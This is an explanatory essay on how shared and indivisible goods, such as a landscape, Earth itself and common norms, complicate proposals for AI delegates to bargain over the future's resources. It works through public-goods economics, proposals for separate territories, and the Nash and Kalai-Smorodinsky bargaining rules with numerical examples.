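# Shared and indivisible goods when AIs bargain over the future's resources

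## Goods that cannot be divided into shares

A shared good is something whose single state affects many people at once, such as the view across a valley, the planet Earth or the customs of a society. Shared goods pose a problem for some proposals about a future with very capable AI, in which AI systems negotiate over the available resources and each person, or each system of values, receives a portion. Land, energy and computing power can be divided this way, but a view cannot, because everyone who looks sees the same one. Proposed ways of handling shared goods include separate territories for people who want different things, a single bargain over everything at once, AI agents that put prices on shared goods, taxes and contracts to pay for them, and voting rules that give minorities a proportional say.

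A *party* is any person, group or value system with a claim in the bargain, and an AI with wishes of its own could be one. A *delegate* is an AI that negotiates for one party. A party's *share* is the resources it may use as it likes.

### The bargain that the proposals assume

Most of the proposals start from the wealth that might come from superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips people at nearly everything. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, cite estimates that spacecraft from Earth could eventually reach between a billion billion and a hundred billion billion stars. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, roughly one for every two people now alive. Wealth on Earth would grow long before anyone reached another galaxy. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world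 output could pay every person $40,000 a year once the world economy had grown 50- to 75-fold, which takes about six doublings.

Wealth on this scale leaves a lot of room for trade. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of a multi-millionaire who badly wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. The collector can buy most of them while controlling a tiny part of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. Superintelligent delegates could make similar trades on behalf of whole moral outlooks. They would have plenty of time to find deals that suit both sides, and they might be able to write contracts that neither side could break. Suppose most people want a recognisable, common-sense utopia, and a smaller group are total utilitarians,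 who want as much wellbeing in total as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want.

The deal works because the two sides want different places. It would work less well if the utilitarians also cared how people in the Milky Way treated their animals, or if half the majority wanted Earth left alone and the other half wanted to rebuild it. A mistake in the deal might also be hard to undo. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this century could lock in values, institutions and distributions of resources indefinitely.

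### Four properties of a good

Economists sort goods by rivalry and excludability. A good is *rivalrous* if one person's use leaves less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which Sally cannot eat once Bob has eaten it, with a Bruckner symphony, which she can enjoy without taking anything away from his enjoyment. A good is *excludable* if somebody can keep others from enjoying it. A landowner can fence a field, but someone who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from walking in its light. A *public good* is neither rivalrous nor excludable, and national defence is the usual example. Some goods have only one of the two properties. Fish stocks are rivalrous, but it is hard to keep people from fishing them, while a film in a cinema is excludable but not rivalrous.

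In a passage reproduced in Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods*, the economist Paul Samuelson distinguishes private from public goods by how much each person gets. If two people divide a total X of bread, a private good, their portions add up to the total: X₁ + X₂ = X. If X is a public good, each of them gets all of it, so X₁ = X and X₂ = X. This also means that nobody can opt out. People who would like less national defence get the same amount as everyone else, and a playground that pleases parents may be a nuisance to the people next door.

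Whether a good is *divisible* is separate from whether it is private or public. An *indivisible good* loses its value when split, and many indivisible goods are private. For example, if two collectors want the same Roman coin, half each is no use to them, but one can have the coin and the other something else, or they can take turns or toss for it. Clean air, by contrast, is a public good that comes in degrees. A city can settle for slightly more or less of it, but everyone in the city breathes the same air.

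A good is *replaceable* for a party if a substitute or a large enough payment would leave that party just as well off, so replaceability depends on the person as well as the thing. In Forethought's story, most owners of Caesar coins sell them to a collector. A few refuse for sentimental reasons, and no sum the collector is likely to offer would compensate them.

An *externality* is an effect of a transaction on people who took no part in it. Factory smoke is a harmful externality, and the pollination an orchard gets from a neighbour's bees is a beneficial one. Public goods always create externalities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but an externality need not involve a public good. Pollination is not a public good, because bees can work in only one orchard at a time and a beekeeper can move the hives.

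The study of fair division, a branch of mathematics and computer science, treats dividing private goods as a special case of making shared decisions. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, consider groups that must decide several issues at once, where one decision can benefit many people. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) fits the allocation of private items into this framework by treating each item as an issue and the n people who might receive it as the alternatives. This works even when people care about who else gets what. But not every shared decision can be described as an allocation of items, because an alternative such as "leave the valley as it is" has no recipient, and any number of people may welcome it.

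### A landscape, a planet and a set of norms

The appearance of a shared landscape matters to those who can see it. A party that cares only about its own view loses nothing when somebody builds over a valley on the far side of the planet. Economists would call the view a local public good, like the fire service of one city district.

Earth is a single object, and people can value its integrity, meaning its survival more or less as it is, without seeing it. Environmental economists call this existence value. A party that has moved to another galaxy may still want the planet left alone, and distance does not weaken its claim. Many people want this for moral reasons. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term *moral public good* for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons and not for their own use, and includes environmental protection among its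 examples. Nobody can be excluded from such a good, because once it exists, everyone who wanted it to exist has what they wanted, wherever they are and whoever provided it.

Common norms concern how other people behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the deliberately silly example of white socks worn with sandals. People who dislike the sight have to put up with it because present norms leave the choice to the wearer, but a society with different norms could favor those who object. Weightier norms work the same way and can apply to people who never agreed to them. In 1890, after long pressure from the US federal government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a divine revelation against plural marriage, and the church prohibited it. Forethought notes that most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy. Norms can be divided to some extent, since two towns can have different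 dress codes. A norm against cruelty is harder to confine to one town because the people who hold it usually mean it to apply in other towns too.

| Good | Rivalrous? | Excludable? | Divisible? | Replaceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rare coin | Yes | Yes | No | For most owners |
| Clean air | No | No | By degree | Yes, by equally clean air |
| The look of a landscape | No | Only by distance | Hardly | Depends on the party |
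| The integrity of Earth | No | No | No | Depends on the party |
| Common norms | No | Only by separation | Partly | Depends on the party |

### Linear and satiable values

How hard a party is to satisfy also depends on how much it values additional resources. Values are *linear* if twice the resources are always twice as good, as they are for a party that wants as many happy lives as possible or as many shrines to itself as possible. Values are *satiable* if a limited amount of resources can almost fully satisfy them, as with a wish for a comfortable house.

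One person can have both kinds. In a model from Forethought's essay on moral public goods, someone who spends x dollars on ordinary comforts and y dollars on simulated copies of themselves gets a benefit of √x + 0.025y, plus a third term for goods that everybody values. Each further dollar of comfort adds less than the one before. Once the person has spent $400 on comforts, the next dollar of comfort adds 0.025, the same as a dollar of copies, so they spend the rest on copies, whether they have ten thousand dollars or ten billion. The square root keeps rising, so comforts in this model are not strictly satiable, but the person spends as if they were.

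When resources are abundant, satiable values can be satisfied with a small share of them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about people's wish to eat meat and a little about animals. The planner allows factory farming while the economy is small and legislates against it once the economy is large enough. At extremely high levels of wealth, it hardly matters how much the planner cares about animals, as long as the planner cares at all.

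That proviso matters a lot for shared goods. Getting richer will not make a majority protect an old landscape it doesn't care about. A party with modest wants can also be hard to compensate. Someone who only wants Earth left alone is asking for very little of the universe's matter, but offering them a thousand other galaxies instead would not give them what they want.

### When a shared good is worth its cost

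Economists judge whether a public good is worth its cost by adding up what it is worth to everyone. The test is named after Samuelson, who set out the theory in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a radio station that costs 150. Bob and Sally would each pay at most 100 for it, so neither would buy it alone. Because both can listen, the station is worth 200 in total, and they can split the cost in a way that leaves both better off, provided neither free-rides by holding back in the hope that the other will pay. With a private good, each buyer must value what they get at no less than it costs.

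When a good comes in larger or smaller amounts, the same reasoning applies to the last unit. The economics lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* work this out for Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. The size of the flat is efficient when

MRS(Cecil) + MRS(Dorothy) = c,

where each MRS, or marginal rate of substitution, is the amount of private goods that the person would give up for one more unit of flat, and c is what that unit costs in private goods. If the sum is above c, a larger flat would be worth the money to the two of them together.

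A numerical example shows how much the result of this test can differ from that of a vote. Ten parties hold 20 units of resources each and look out on the same landscape. Converting it, say to solar collectors, would give each party 2 more units. Two of the parties would each give up as many as 15 units to save the landscape, and the other eight do not care about it at all. If the landscape's value counts in the same units as resources, the parties end up as follows.

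| | If they keep the landscape | If they convert it |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two who value it | 20 + 15 = 35 | 22 |
| Each of the other eight | 20 | 22 |
| All ten together | 230 | 220 |

Converting the landscape would give each of the ten parties 2 units, or 20 in total. Keeping it is worth 30 units in total, so keeping it passes Samuelson's test by 10 units. In a vote, however, conversion wins by eight to two.

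The vote count would be the same whether the two parties valued the landscape at 3 units each or at 3,000. A vote can also preserve a landscape that is worth less than what converting it would yield. If six parties valued it at 3 units each, they would outvote the other four and keep it, although it would be worth only 18 units in total and converting it would yield 20. Making everyone richer would not fix the problem, since eight parties with 20 million units each would still gain 2 by converting, however little 2 units meant to them by then. Forethought lists majority rule among the possible obstacles to a good outcome because a majority may ban things that it does not especially value but a minority values highly. Forethought observes in its later essay that public spending has the same weakness, because a minority may pay taxes for goods it is indifferent to while the goods it wants go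 unfunded.

Samuelson's test has limits too. It shows that the gains are large enough to cover the losses, but not that anyone will cover them. If the ten keep the landscape and nobody is compensated, eight of them are 2 units worse off than they might have been, even though the other two could have made up the difference. How much the two would have to give the other eight depends on the rules of the bargain, especially on what everyone gets if the talks fail, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. The units also measure what a party would give up, which is different from how much it minds. A party with only 5 units could not offer 15, however much the landscape meant to it. This problem doesn't arise in the example because the parties have equal holdings, but it would in a real bargain among unequal parties.

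### Why equal shares leave the question open

The ten parties have equal shares of resources before and after the decision, whichever way it goes. This is hard to fault as a division of resources, but it does not determine what happens to the landscape. Dividing the land itself would not help much, because preserving two tenths of the valley and covering the rest with solar collectors would not keep the view that the two parties wanted. If one party gets the whole valley, the outcome depends on which party it is.

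A lottery comes closer to a real share. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) models a public decision as a lottery over the alternatives. A lottery with a one-in-five chance of keeping the landscape would give the two parties influence in proportion to their size. But the landscape still ends up either intact or gone, and four times out of five the group gives up 10 units of value.

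The standard tests of a fair division are not much use either. Envy-freeness requires that nobody would rather have another person's bundle. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) notes that this test is empty for public goods, because everybody gets the same outcome. Proportionality requires that each of n people get at least one nth of what their best available outcome would give them. In the landscape example, counting only what the decision brings, the two who value the view could get 15 each at best, so each is entitled to 1.5, and conversion gives each of them 2. The other eight could get 2 each at best, so each is entitled to 0.2, and preservation gives them nothing. Conversion therefore passes the test for all ten parties and preservation fails it for eight, even though preservation is worth more in total.

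Sometimes no outcome can guarantee everyone even a small fixed fraction of their proportional share. Fain and colleagues give the example of two people and two possible outcomes, each of which benefits only one of them, so one person must get nothing. Compromise is easier when several decisions are made together. The same paper considers four projects that were on the ballot in Durham, North Carolina, in 2016: a school, a library, a community college and a museum. Suppose there is money for two, and slightly more than half the voters want the school and the library, while slightly fewer than half want the college and the museum. A simple vote count would fund the school and the library, leaving almost half the voters with nothing they wanted. Funding the school and the college would be a reasonable compromise, but it is possible only because there is more than one thing to decide. If ten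 parties must decide the use of a single landscape, they have only resources to trade for it.

*Fair Allocation of goods and chores* (2023) observes that private goods cause tension between people with similar preferences, who want the same items, whereas public goods cause tension between people with different preferences. The exchange of the Milky Way for the other galaxies succeeded because the two groups had such different tastes. If the same groups had to run one planet together, those different tastes would cause conflict.

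Shares themselves depend on a shared good, the common norms that determine what an owner may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a chainsaw, whose owner is entitled to cut down their own trees but not their neighbour's. If one party's share includes a hillside in full view of the other nine, nobody can say how much the share is worth until somebody decides whether it includes the right to cover that hillside with solar collectors.

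## Giving each party its own territory

Parties that disagree about how a hillside should look can settle the dispute by each taking a separate region. If the regions are far enough apart that nobody's solar collectors spoil anyone else's view, the people in each region can decide how its hills should look and which customs to follow. People who agree about such things can live together, and everyone has to agree only on the borders.

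Dividing the land works very well for the ten parties of the landscape example when there is land to spare. Suppose they own five equally sunny valleys, out of sight of one another, and the two parties who value a view care only about the first. Collectors would yield 20 units in each valley. If the group covers all five, each party's share of the yield is 10 units, and everyone ends up with 20 + 10 = 30. If they divide the land instead, two parties out of ten are entitled to one valley out of five. The two take the first valley and leave it as it is. The view is worth 15 units to each of them, so they have 20 + 15 = 35. The other eight cover the remaining four valleys and still have 30 units each. The minority uses only its own share of the land to keep the view, so it doesn't need anyone else's vote.

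The scheme fails if there is only one valley, because two of its ten plots are not enough for a view. The two could still offer to buy the other eight plots, but then they would be bargaining over a shared good, which the territories were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Earth for some values, distant galaxies for others

*Stratified Utopia* (Nardo, 2025) applies the idea to the whole reachable universe. It distinguishes "mundane" from "exotic" values. Mundane values, such as raising children, partying at the weekend and being admired by one's peers, are satiable and concern the near future and the physical world around Earth. Exotic values, such as maximizing total wellbeing, are linear. People who hold them don't mind whether what they value occurs here or in a distant galaxy, soon or in a trillion years, in flesh or in a computer. Most people hold some of both.

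In a stratified utopia, these values get different concentric layers of space. On Earth, people still drive cars, do ordinary jobs and go to parties, but factory farming and extreme poverty have ended. Farther out, people live for centuries, redesign their bodies or inhabit simulated worlds. The outermost layers may hold no people at all, only matter arranged to produce as much wellbeing, or as much of something stranger, as possible.

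A footnote in *Stratified Utopia* works through a numerical example. Let x be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and y the fraction of distant resources that does. Then

mundane utility = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

exotic utility = x + 100y

Each side cares 100 times as much about one region as about the other, and would get 101 if it had everything.

| Division | Mundane utility | Exotic utility |
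|---|---|---|
| Each side gets half of each region | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Mundane side gets the nearby region, exotic side the distant one | 100 | 100 |
| The reverse | 1 | 1 |

By specialising, each side goes from 50.5 to 100, which is 99% of what it would get from owning the whole universe. If failed talks would lead to an equal split of both regions, two standard bargaining rules select this outcome. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

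The result depends on the exotic side caring little about the nearby region. Suppose it cared as much about that region as the mundane side does, so that its utility was 100x + 100y. The Nash solution would then give the exotic side all the distant resources and about a quarter of the nearby ones, and each side would gain 24.75 instead of 49.5. Even those gains depend on a quarter of the nearby region being worth a quarter of the whole, which it isn't if both sides want Earth in one piece.

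William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, describe a trade with the same structure, in which most people keep the Milky Way and total utilitarians take the other galaxies. They expect groups to keep preferring different places even in a very advanced society. Some may care about the solar system for its own sake, while others look for rocky planets to live on or beautiful regions to preserve. They are less hopeful about trade between groups that both have linear values but disagree about how to use the same resources. In their example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, so each has less to gain from a deal with the other than from one with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Separate territories would keep Annie and Bob from fighting, but each would get only what their own share could produce.

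Living apart can also be wasteful. Forethought imagines people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom creating one society that is both very blissful and very wise. Each group would benefit from all the resources instead of only those in its own territory.

Nardo thinks a stratified utopia would be desirable but unlikely. *Stratified Utopia* gives a 75% chance that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division takes place, 45% that they still call for different resources by then, and 30% that the division lasts. Their product is about 5%. Nardo calls this multiplication naive, and it is valid only if each figure assumes that the previous conditions hold.

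The 45% matters most for shared goods. People with modest wants might give their delegates open-ended orders, such as making as much money as possible, and end up competing for distant galaxies. They might also want to outrank their neighbours, which no fixed amount of wealth can guarantee. Long conversations with a superintelligence might persuade them that there is nothing special about here and now. But some attachments are hard to redirect. A believer for whom Mecca or the Ganges is sacred would not accept an equivalent site elsewhere. The figure for persistence is low because contracts signed now may not bind anyone in the far future. A party that changes its mind about Earth could take it if attack turns out to be easier than defence.

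### A private world for each person

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that an AI build a private utopia for each individual, as isolated from the others as that person wished. The AI could populate it with new people it created, and groups that agreed on a common utopia could share one. Nobody could put a simulation of an existing person in their world without that person's consent. Kosoy offers this as a lower bound, meaning that a reasonable bargain should leave everyone at least this well off. People could then improve on it through further deals.

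Simulated worlds would remove the shortage of valleys. Anyone content with a perfect copy of a landscape could have one, so people with different plans for the same hills could each be satisfied. Kosoy thinks most people would lose little by this arrangement because they don't care much about what happens far away from them.

Separate territories would work less well for people whose wishes involve other people. Someone who wants the respect of their actual colleagues can't get it from characters created for the purpose. Two friends who want each other's company but different surroundings have to choose one set of surroundings or see less of each other. A copy of Earth wouldn't satisfy someone who wants the original to survive. Some people may also object to what others do in their private worlds, even if they never see it.

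### What it costs to leave Earth alone

For parties that only want energy, sparing Earth would be extremely cheap. Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and is about 149.6 million km from the Sun, so the fraction of sunlight that it intercepts is

π × 6,371² / (4π × 149,600,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion. A civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could let this light through and keep the rest. The gap in the collectors would have to be larger than the fraction suggests, because the Sun is a wide disc and Earth moves around it, but a second set of collectors farther out could catch most of the light that missed Earth.

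The loss is even smaller as a share of everything within reach. If there are at least a billion billion reachable stars, as Bostrom and colleagues report, then leaving the Sun and its planets alone would give up at most about one part in a billion billion. Leaving the Milky Way alone would give up one of some 4 billion reachable galaxies. Aliens might claim many of the others first. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues which suggests that humanity would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even at the low end, giving up one galaxy would lose only 0.001% of the total.

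A party may refuse to give up a resource even when it would lose little by doing so. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares Earth's share of the Sun's output to $77.18 of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and points out that Arnault doesn't give $77.18 to everyone who wants it. The comparison is a good answer to the idea that a superintelligence with no interest in people would leave Earth alone because space is big. It has less force in a bargain where one party cares about Earth and has galaxies to trade, since that party could make up for the other side's loss by giving it a small amount in return.

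The size of the loss also depends on what the other side wants and how soon. The essay *On Eating the Sun* describes the Sun as the most "nutritious" thing in the neighbourhood, meaning it has the most mass and energy for building computers. It is 8 light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within 4 light-years. A party that can wait a billion years for other galaxies gives up almost nothing by leaving the Sun alone, but one that wants as much computation as possible within the next few years gives up nearly everything it could reach. The impatient party would want to take the Sun apart, so a gap in the collectors would not be an adequate compromise. A reader commenting on the essay objected that in any roughly democratic system many people, probably the vast majority, would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies.

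### Rival wishes for Earth

Parties that agree to spare Earth must still agree on what sparing it means. Nardo's scheme assigns the planet to mundane values, but people with mundane values can want incompatible things from the same place, as the rival claims to some holy sites show. Not all the other parties want to be elsewhere, either. In the discussion under *Stratified Utopia*, Nardo considers a party whose utility is −1 if there is any suffering on Earth and 0 if there is none. Offering this party distant galaxies would make no difference to it. Nardo has no good answer to such cases but thinks they are rare, because people who worry most about suffering usually worry about it everywhere and so have more at stake in distant galaxies. Another participant replied that people already have opposite wishes for the natural world, so any given future will disappoint some of them.

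An appendix to *Stratified Utopia* considers taking turns, a common way to share something indivisible. People with mundane values could have everything for the first million years, and people with exotic values could have everything after that. Nardo prefers to divide space, because under a division of time, people born after the handover would lose their world and the exotic side would eventually convert every sacred site. Once a preserver hands a valley over to a builder, it is hard to restore.

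People who want both an altered body and a life on Earth are harder for the scheme to accommodate, because the two wishes belong to different layers. Lives lasting centuries begin two layers out from the ordinary world, and mechanical bodies five layers out. A reader asked whether anyone who wanted such changes would have to leave Earth. Nardo replied that this seemed a plausible outcome of the bargaining, but would be unnecessary if the other residents didn't mind having immortal robots as neighbours. Earth's residents would therefore need a common norm about what their neighbours may become, and separating people into layers gives them no way to choose one.

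Another suggestion in the discussion is that everyone could stay on Earth and also have millions of copies in space. The copies on Earth would remain traditional humans, so the restriction would affect only a tiny fraction of each person's copies. This might satisfy someone who wants some version of themselves to have a mechanical body, but not someone who wants to walk around their home town on Earth in one.

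The layers also require what *Stratified Utopia* calls firewalls, which stop information about the outer layers from reaching the inner ones. Nardo argues that people would find it hard to care about ordinary things if they knew what was going on elsewhere. But with firewalls, many people on Earth could not choose a longer life, because they would not know it was available. Nardo accepts that this seems unjust and proposes moving people outward when they die, if they would endorse the move on reflection.

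### A central body for what crosses the borders

Political versions of separation have always had to deal with neighbours. The best known is the philosopher Robert Nozick's framework for utopia, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Bader's *The framework for utopia* explains the thought experiment behind it. Everyone can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them, and the inhabitants can stay or imagine worlds of their own. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world that they would rather live in. Stable worlds are utopias, and people with different values will live in different ones.

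In real life, people form communities instead of imagining worlds, and a minimal state provides the setting. The state is libertarian, but the communities can be anything their members consent to. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that one community might have private property and another be a kibbutz, or one might centre public life on a particular form of worship while another stayed secular.

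Bader notes two important ways the real world differs from the thought experiment: moving to a new community can be very expensive, and communities impinge on one another. Bader therefore counts a community as a utopia only if its members would stay even when moving cost nothing and nobody coerced them. This test rules out communities that hold their members captive, but a community could pass it while polluting its neighbours' air. Unique things create a further difference, because every imagined world can have its own Earth, but only one set of people can decide what happens to the real one.

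Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) gives the central body more jobs. A wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and offers a free ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservatives, social-justice activists and people who want to lose weight all set up communities with their own rules. A central government, UniGov, runs a joint army that stops communities from invading one another. UniGov also forces communities to cut carbon emissions that threaten the others, and stops them from broadcasting to communities that don't want to listen. It taxes people who raise their children in a community with expensive schools and then leave to avoid paying for the schools.

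UniGov's most important job is to protect the right to leave. Anyone can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy. Because children may not know they can leave, UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a representative to teach every child about the other communities. These rules are a shared good, and they apply everywhere, including in communities whose founders sailed away to bring up their children without outside interference.

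Deciding how open the borders should be is also difficult. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, applies Nozick's idea to a world with very advanced AI and describes two ways it could go wrong. If ideas cross borders too easily, one culture might replace all the others, perhaps helped by propaganda that AI tailors to each person. If borders are too tight, communities, including bad ones, become closed enclaves that nobody can leave. A government might even design its citizens' minds so that they never wanted to leave, and then offering them a free ticket out would not protect them. As a remedy, Ramsahoye proposes a central institution in which AIs represent the different cultures.

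The central body also has to decide what counts as a harm, which is the problem that opens Alexander's essay. A strict harm principle forbids little more than violence and theft. A looser one also covers indirect effects, such as the effect of tobacco advertising on how many people smoke, but then almost anyone can find a reason to ban what they dislike. In the archipelago, each community decides what counts as a harm among its own members, but UniGov has to decide what counts as a harm between communities. The essay's rules forbid carbon and unwanted broadcasts, but they don't settle whether a community may cover a mountain that its neighbours can see from their beach.

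Parties that agree something is harmful may still disagree about how much of it to allow. The islands share one atmosphere, so UniGov must set one carbon limit for all of them. In the story a wizard sets up the rules. Without one, a minority that wants a cooler planet than its neighbours do could still write its own laws on local matters such as food and divorce, but its influence over the temperature would depend on how the central body makes decisions.

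## One bargain over everything

A community on Alexander's islands that loses the argument about the carbon limit gets nothing in return. It might do better if all the islands negotiated one agreement on the climate, the land and whatever else they cared about, because it could then concede on other issues in exchange for the limit it wanted.

An agreement like this would divide satisfaction instead of resources, where satisfaction is how far a party gets what it wants from its own share and the shared goods together. A party that loves a valley might be content with very little else if the valley survived.

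In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) argues for aligning very capable AI to a process that responds to everything each person values and how much they value it. Under this process, a bare majority could not simply outvote everyone else, and even someone with very unusual values would have some influence over the future. Writing elsewhere as tylermjohn, John calls for a "bargain solver", a technical tool that would find the agreement that gives everyone as much of what they want as possible, weighted by importance. Existing projects mostly align AI to the written conclusions of citizens' assemblies, which John thinks makes too little use of what AI could do.

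A single bargain over all decisions can have a different result from separate bargains over each one. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) discusses this for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and treats the theories as parties that bargain over what to do. Bargaining over all decisions together allows more trades, since a theory can give way where it has little at stake, but it is hard in practice because someone has to foresee the decisions.

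### The Nash solution

The best-known rule for dividing satisfaction comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he considers two rational people who are equally good at bargaining and know each other's tastes. He measures how much each person wants something by their choices between gambles. If someone finds a Buick exactly as good as a coin toss between a Cadillac and no car, the Buick is worth half as much to them as the Cadillac. These numbers, called utilities, have no natural unit, so they don't show whether Alice wants the Cadillac more than Bob does.

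Let uᵢ be party i's utility under an agreement, and dᵢ its utility at the disagreement point, meaning what it gets if the talks fail. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of everyone's gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Nash proved, for two people, that no other rule has all of these properties:

- *Efficiency*: no other possible agreement would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.
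- *Symmetry*: if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- *Scale invariance*: measuring someone's utility in different units, or from a different zero, makes no difference.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if they would choose an agreement from a long list, they would also choose it from any shorter list that includes it.

The proof starts with units chosen so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each person a gain of 1. No possible agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the first agreement would have a product above 1. We then add imaginary agreements until the set of possibilities is symmetrical, without letting any pair of gains add up to more than 2. By efficiency and symmetry, the solution to this larger problem gives each person a gain of 1. Removing the imaginary agreements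 doesn't change this solution, because of the last property in the list.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings. Without money, the product of their gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which gains Bill 12 and Jack 5. If they can also pay each other, and their utilities are amounts of money, they should make the swap with the largest total gain and split that gain equally. Bill then trades only the book for the same three things, which gains him 18 and Jack nothing, and pays Jack 9.

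### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

The fourth property is the most controversial. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) points out that this property requires the same choice even when removing other options has greatly changed the balance of bargaining power. Suppose Alice and Bob can divide 100 units of utility in any way they like, and get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution is 50 each. Now suppose Alice can no longer get more than 50. The equal split is still possible, so the Nash solution stays the same, even though it now gives Alice the most she could get and Bob only half of the most he could get.

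Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from a different set of axioms. Let mᵢ be the most that party i could get under any agreement that leaves nobody worse off than at the disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement at which every party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂) = … = (uₙ − dₙ) / (mₙ − dₙ)

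Under this rule, Alice would get 33⅓ and Bob 66⅔, each two-thirds of the most they could get. Kalai and Smorodinsky keep Nash's other properties but replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that Bob not end up worse off when new options let him do better at every level of satisfaction for Alice without changing the most she could get.

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) states both rules for any number of parties. With three or more, though, equal fractions can be wasteful, because one party might be able to gain more without leaving anyone else worse off. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, deals with this by first making the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

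Rules that divide satisfaction can divide resources unequally. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies both rules to a pie, where one party's utility is proportional to its slice and the other's is the square root of its slice. The party with linear utility gets two-thirds of the pie under the Nash solution and about 62% under Kalai-Smorodinsky. The other party gets less under both rules because even a small slice satisfies it fairly well. Such a bargain could leave people with modest wants with a small part of the universe.

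### The landscape without side payments

In the landscape example, each of the ten parties has 20 units of resources and would gain 2 more from conversion, while two of them value the view at 15 units each. Suppose they can't pay each other but can agree on a lottery that keeps the landscape with probability p. Nash allows for such lotteries, since a fair bargain might consist of leaving it to chance who gains. The expected utilities are

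22 + 13p for each of the two who care

22 − 2p for each of the other eight.

If the landscape would be converted if talks failed, the eight would refuse any deal that gave it a chance of being kept, because they would be worse off than with no agreement, so p would be 0. If the landscape would stay intact if talks failed, the two would refuse any chance of losing it, so p would be 1. In either case the parties have nothing to bargain about, so the choice of rule makes no difference.

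They have much more to bargain about if failure would leave nobody with anything, not even the 20 units they started with. Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed the private utopias, uses a disagreement point like this for a bargain over the future as a whole: everyone dies. The Nash solution then maximises

(22 + 13p)² × (22 − 2p)⁸,

which is largest at p = 11/13, or about 0.85. The two who care can expect 33 units each and the others about 20.3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets (22 + 13p)/35 equal to (22 − 2p)/22, which gives p ≈ 0.80. Every party then gets about 93% of the most it could have had.

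Two other disagreement points give very different results. In one, failed talks ruin the valley for both purposes but leave everyone their original 20 units. In the other, the parties draw lots and the winner decides, a version of the "random dictator" that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use for moral theories.

| If the talks fail | Chance of keeping the landscape: Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
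| Conversion goes ahead | 0 | 0 |
| The valley is ruined, but everyone has 20 units | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| A party drawn by lot decides | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Nobody has anything | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| The landscape stays | 1 | 1 |

The chance of keeping the landscape therefore depends much more on the disagreement point than on the choice of rule. The Nash solution is especially sensitive to that point because it depends on proportional changes in each party's gain. Giving up 2 units out of 22 is a small concession for the eight when failure would cost them everything, but those 2 units are all they stand to gain when only the valley is at stake.

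The rules also differ in how they treat a lone dissenter. Suppose only one of the ten cares about the landscape, and everyone would get nothing if they failed to agree. The Nash solution then gives a probability of 0 that the landscape is kept, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still gives about 0.80. Keeping the landscape would be worth 15 units in total and converting it would yield 20, so it fails Samuelson's test. In this example, where conversion would leave everyone equally well off, the Nash solution gives the landscape a chance of being kept if and only if it passes that test. The Nash solution also takes account of how strongly parties feel. If two parties valued the landscape at 17 units each instead of 15, it would keep the landscape for certain.

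The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't depend on how many parties are on each side. This protects a lone party whose happiness depends entirely on a valley, but it also protects one who hardly cares about it. If a single party valued the valley at only 3 units, the rule would still preserve the valley with a probability of about 0.32.

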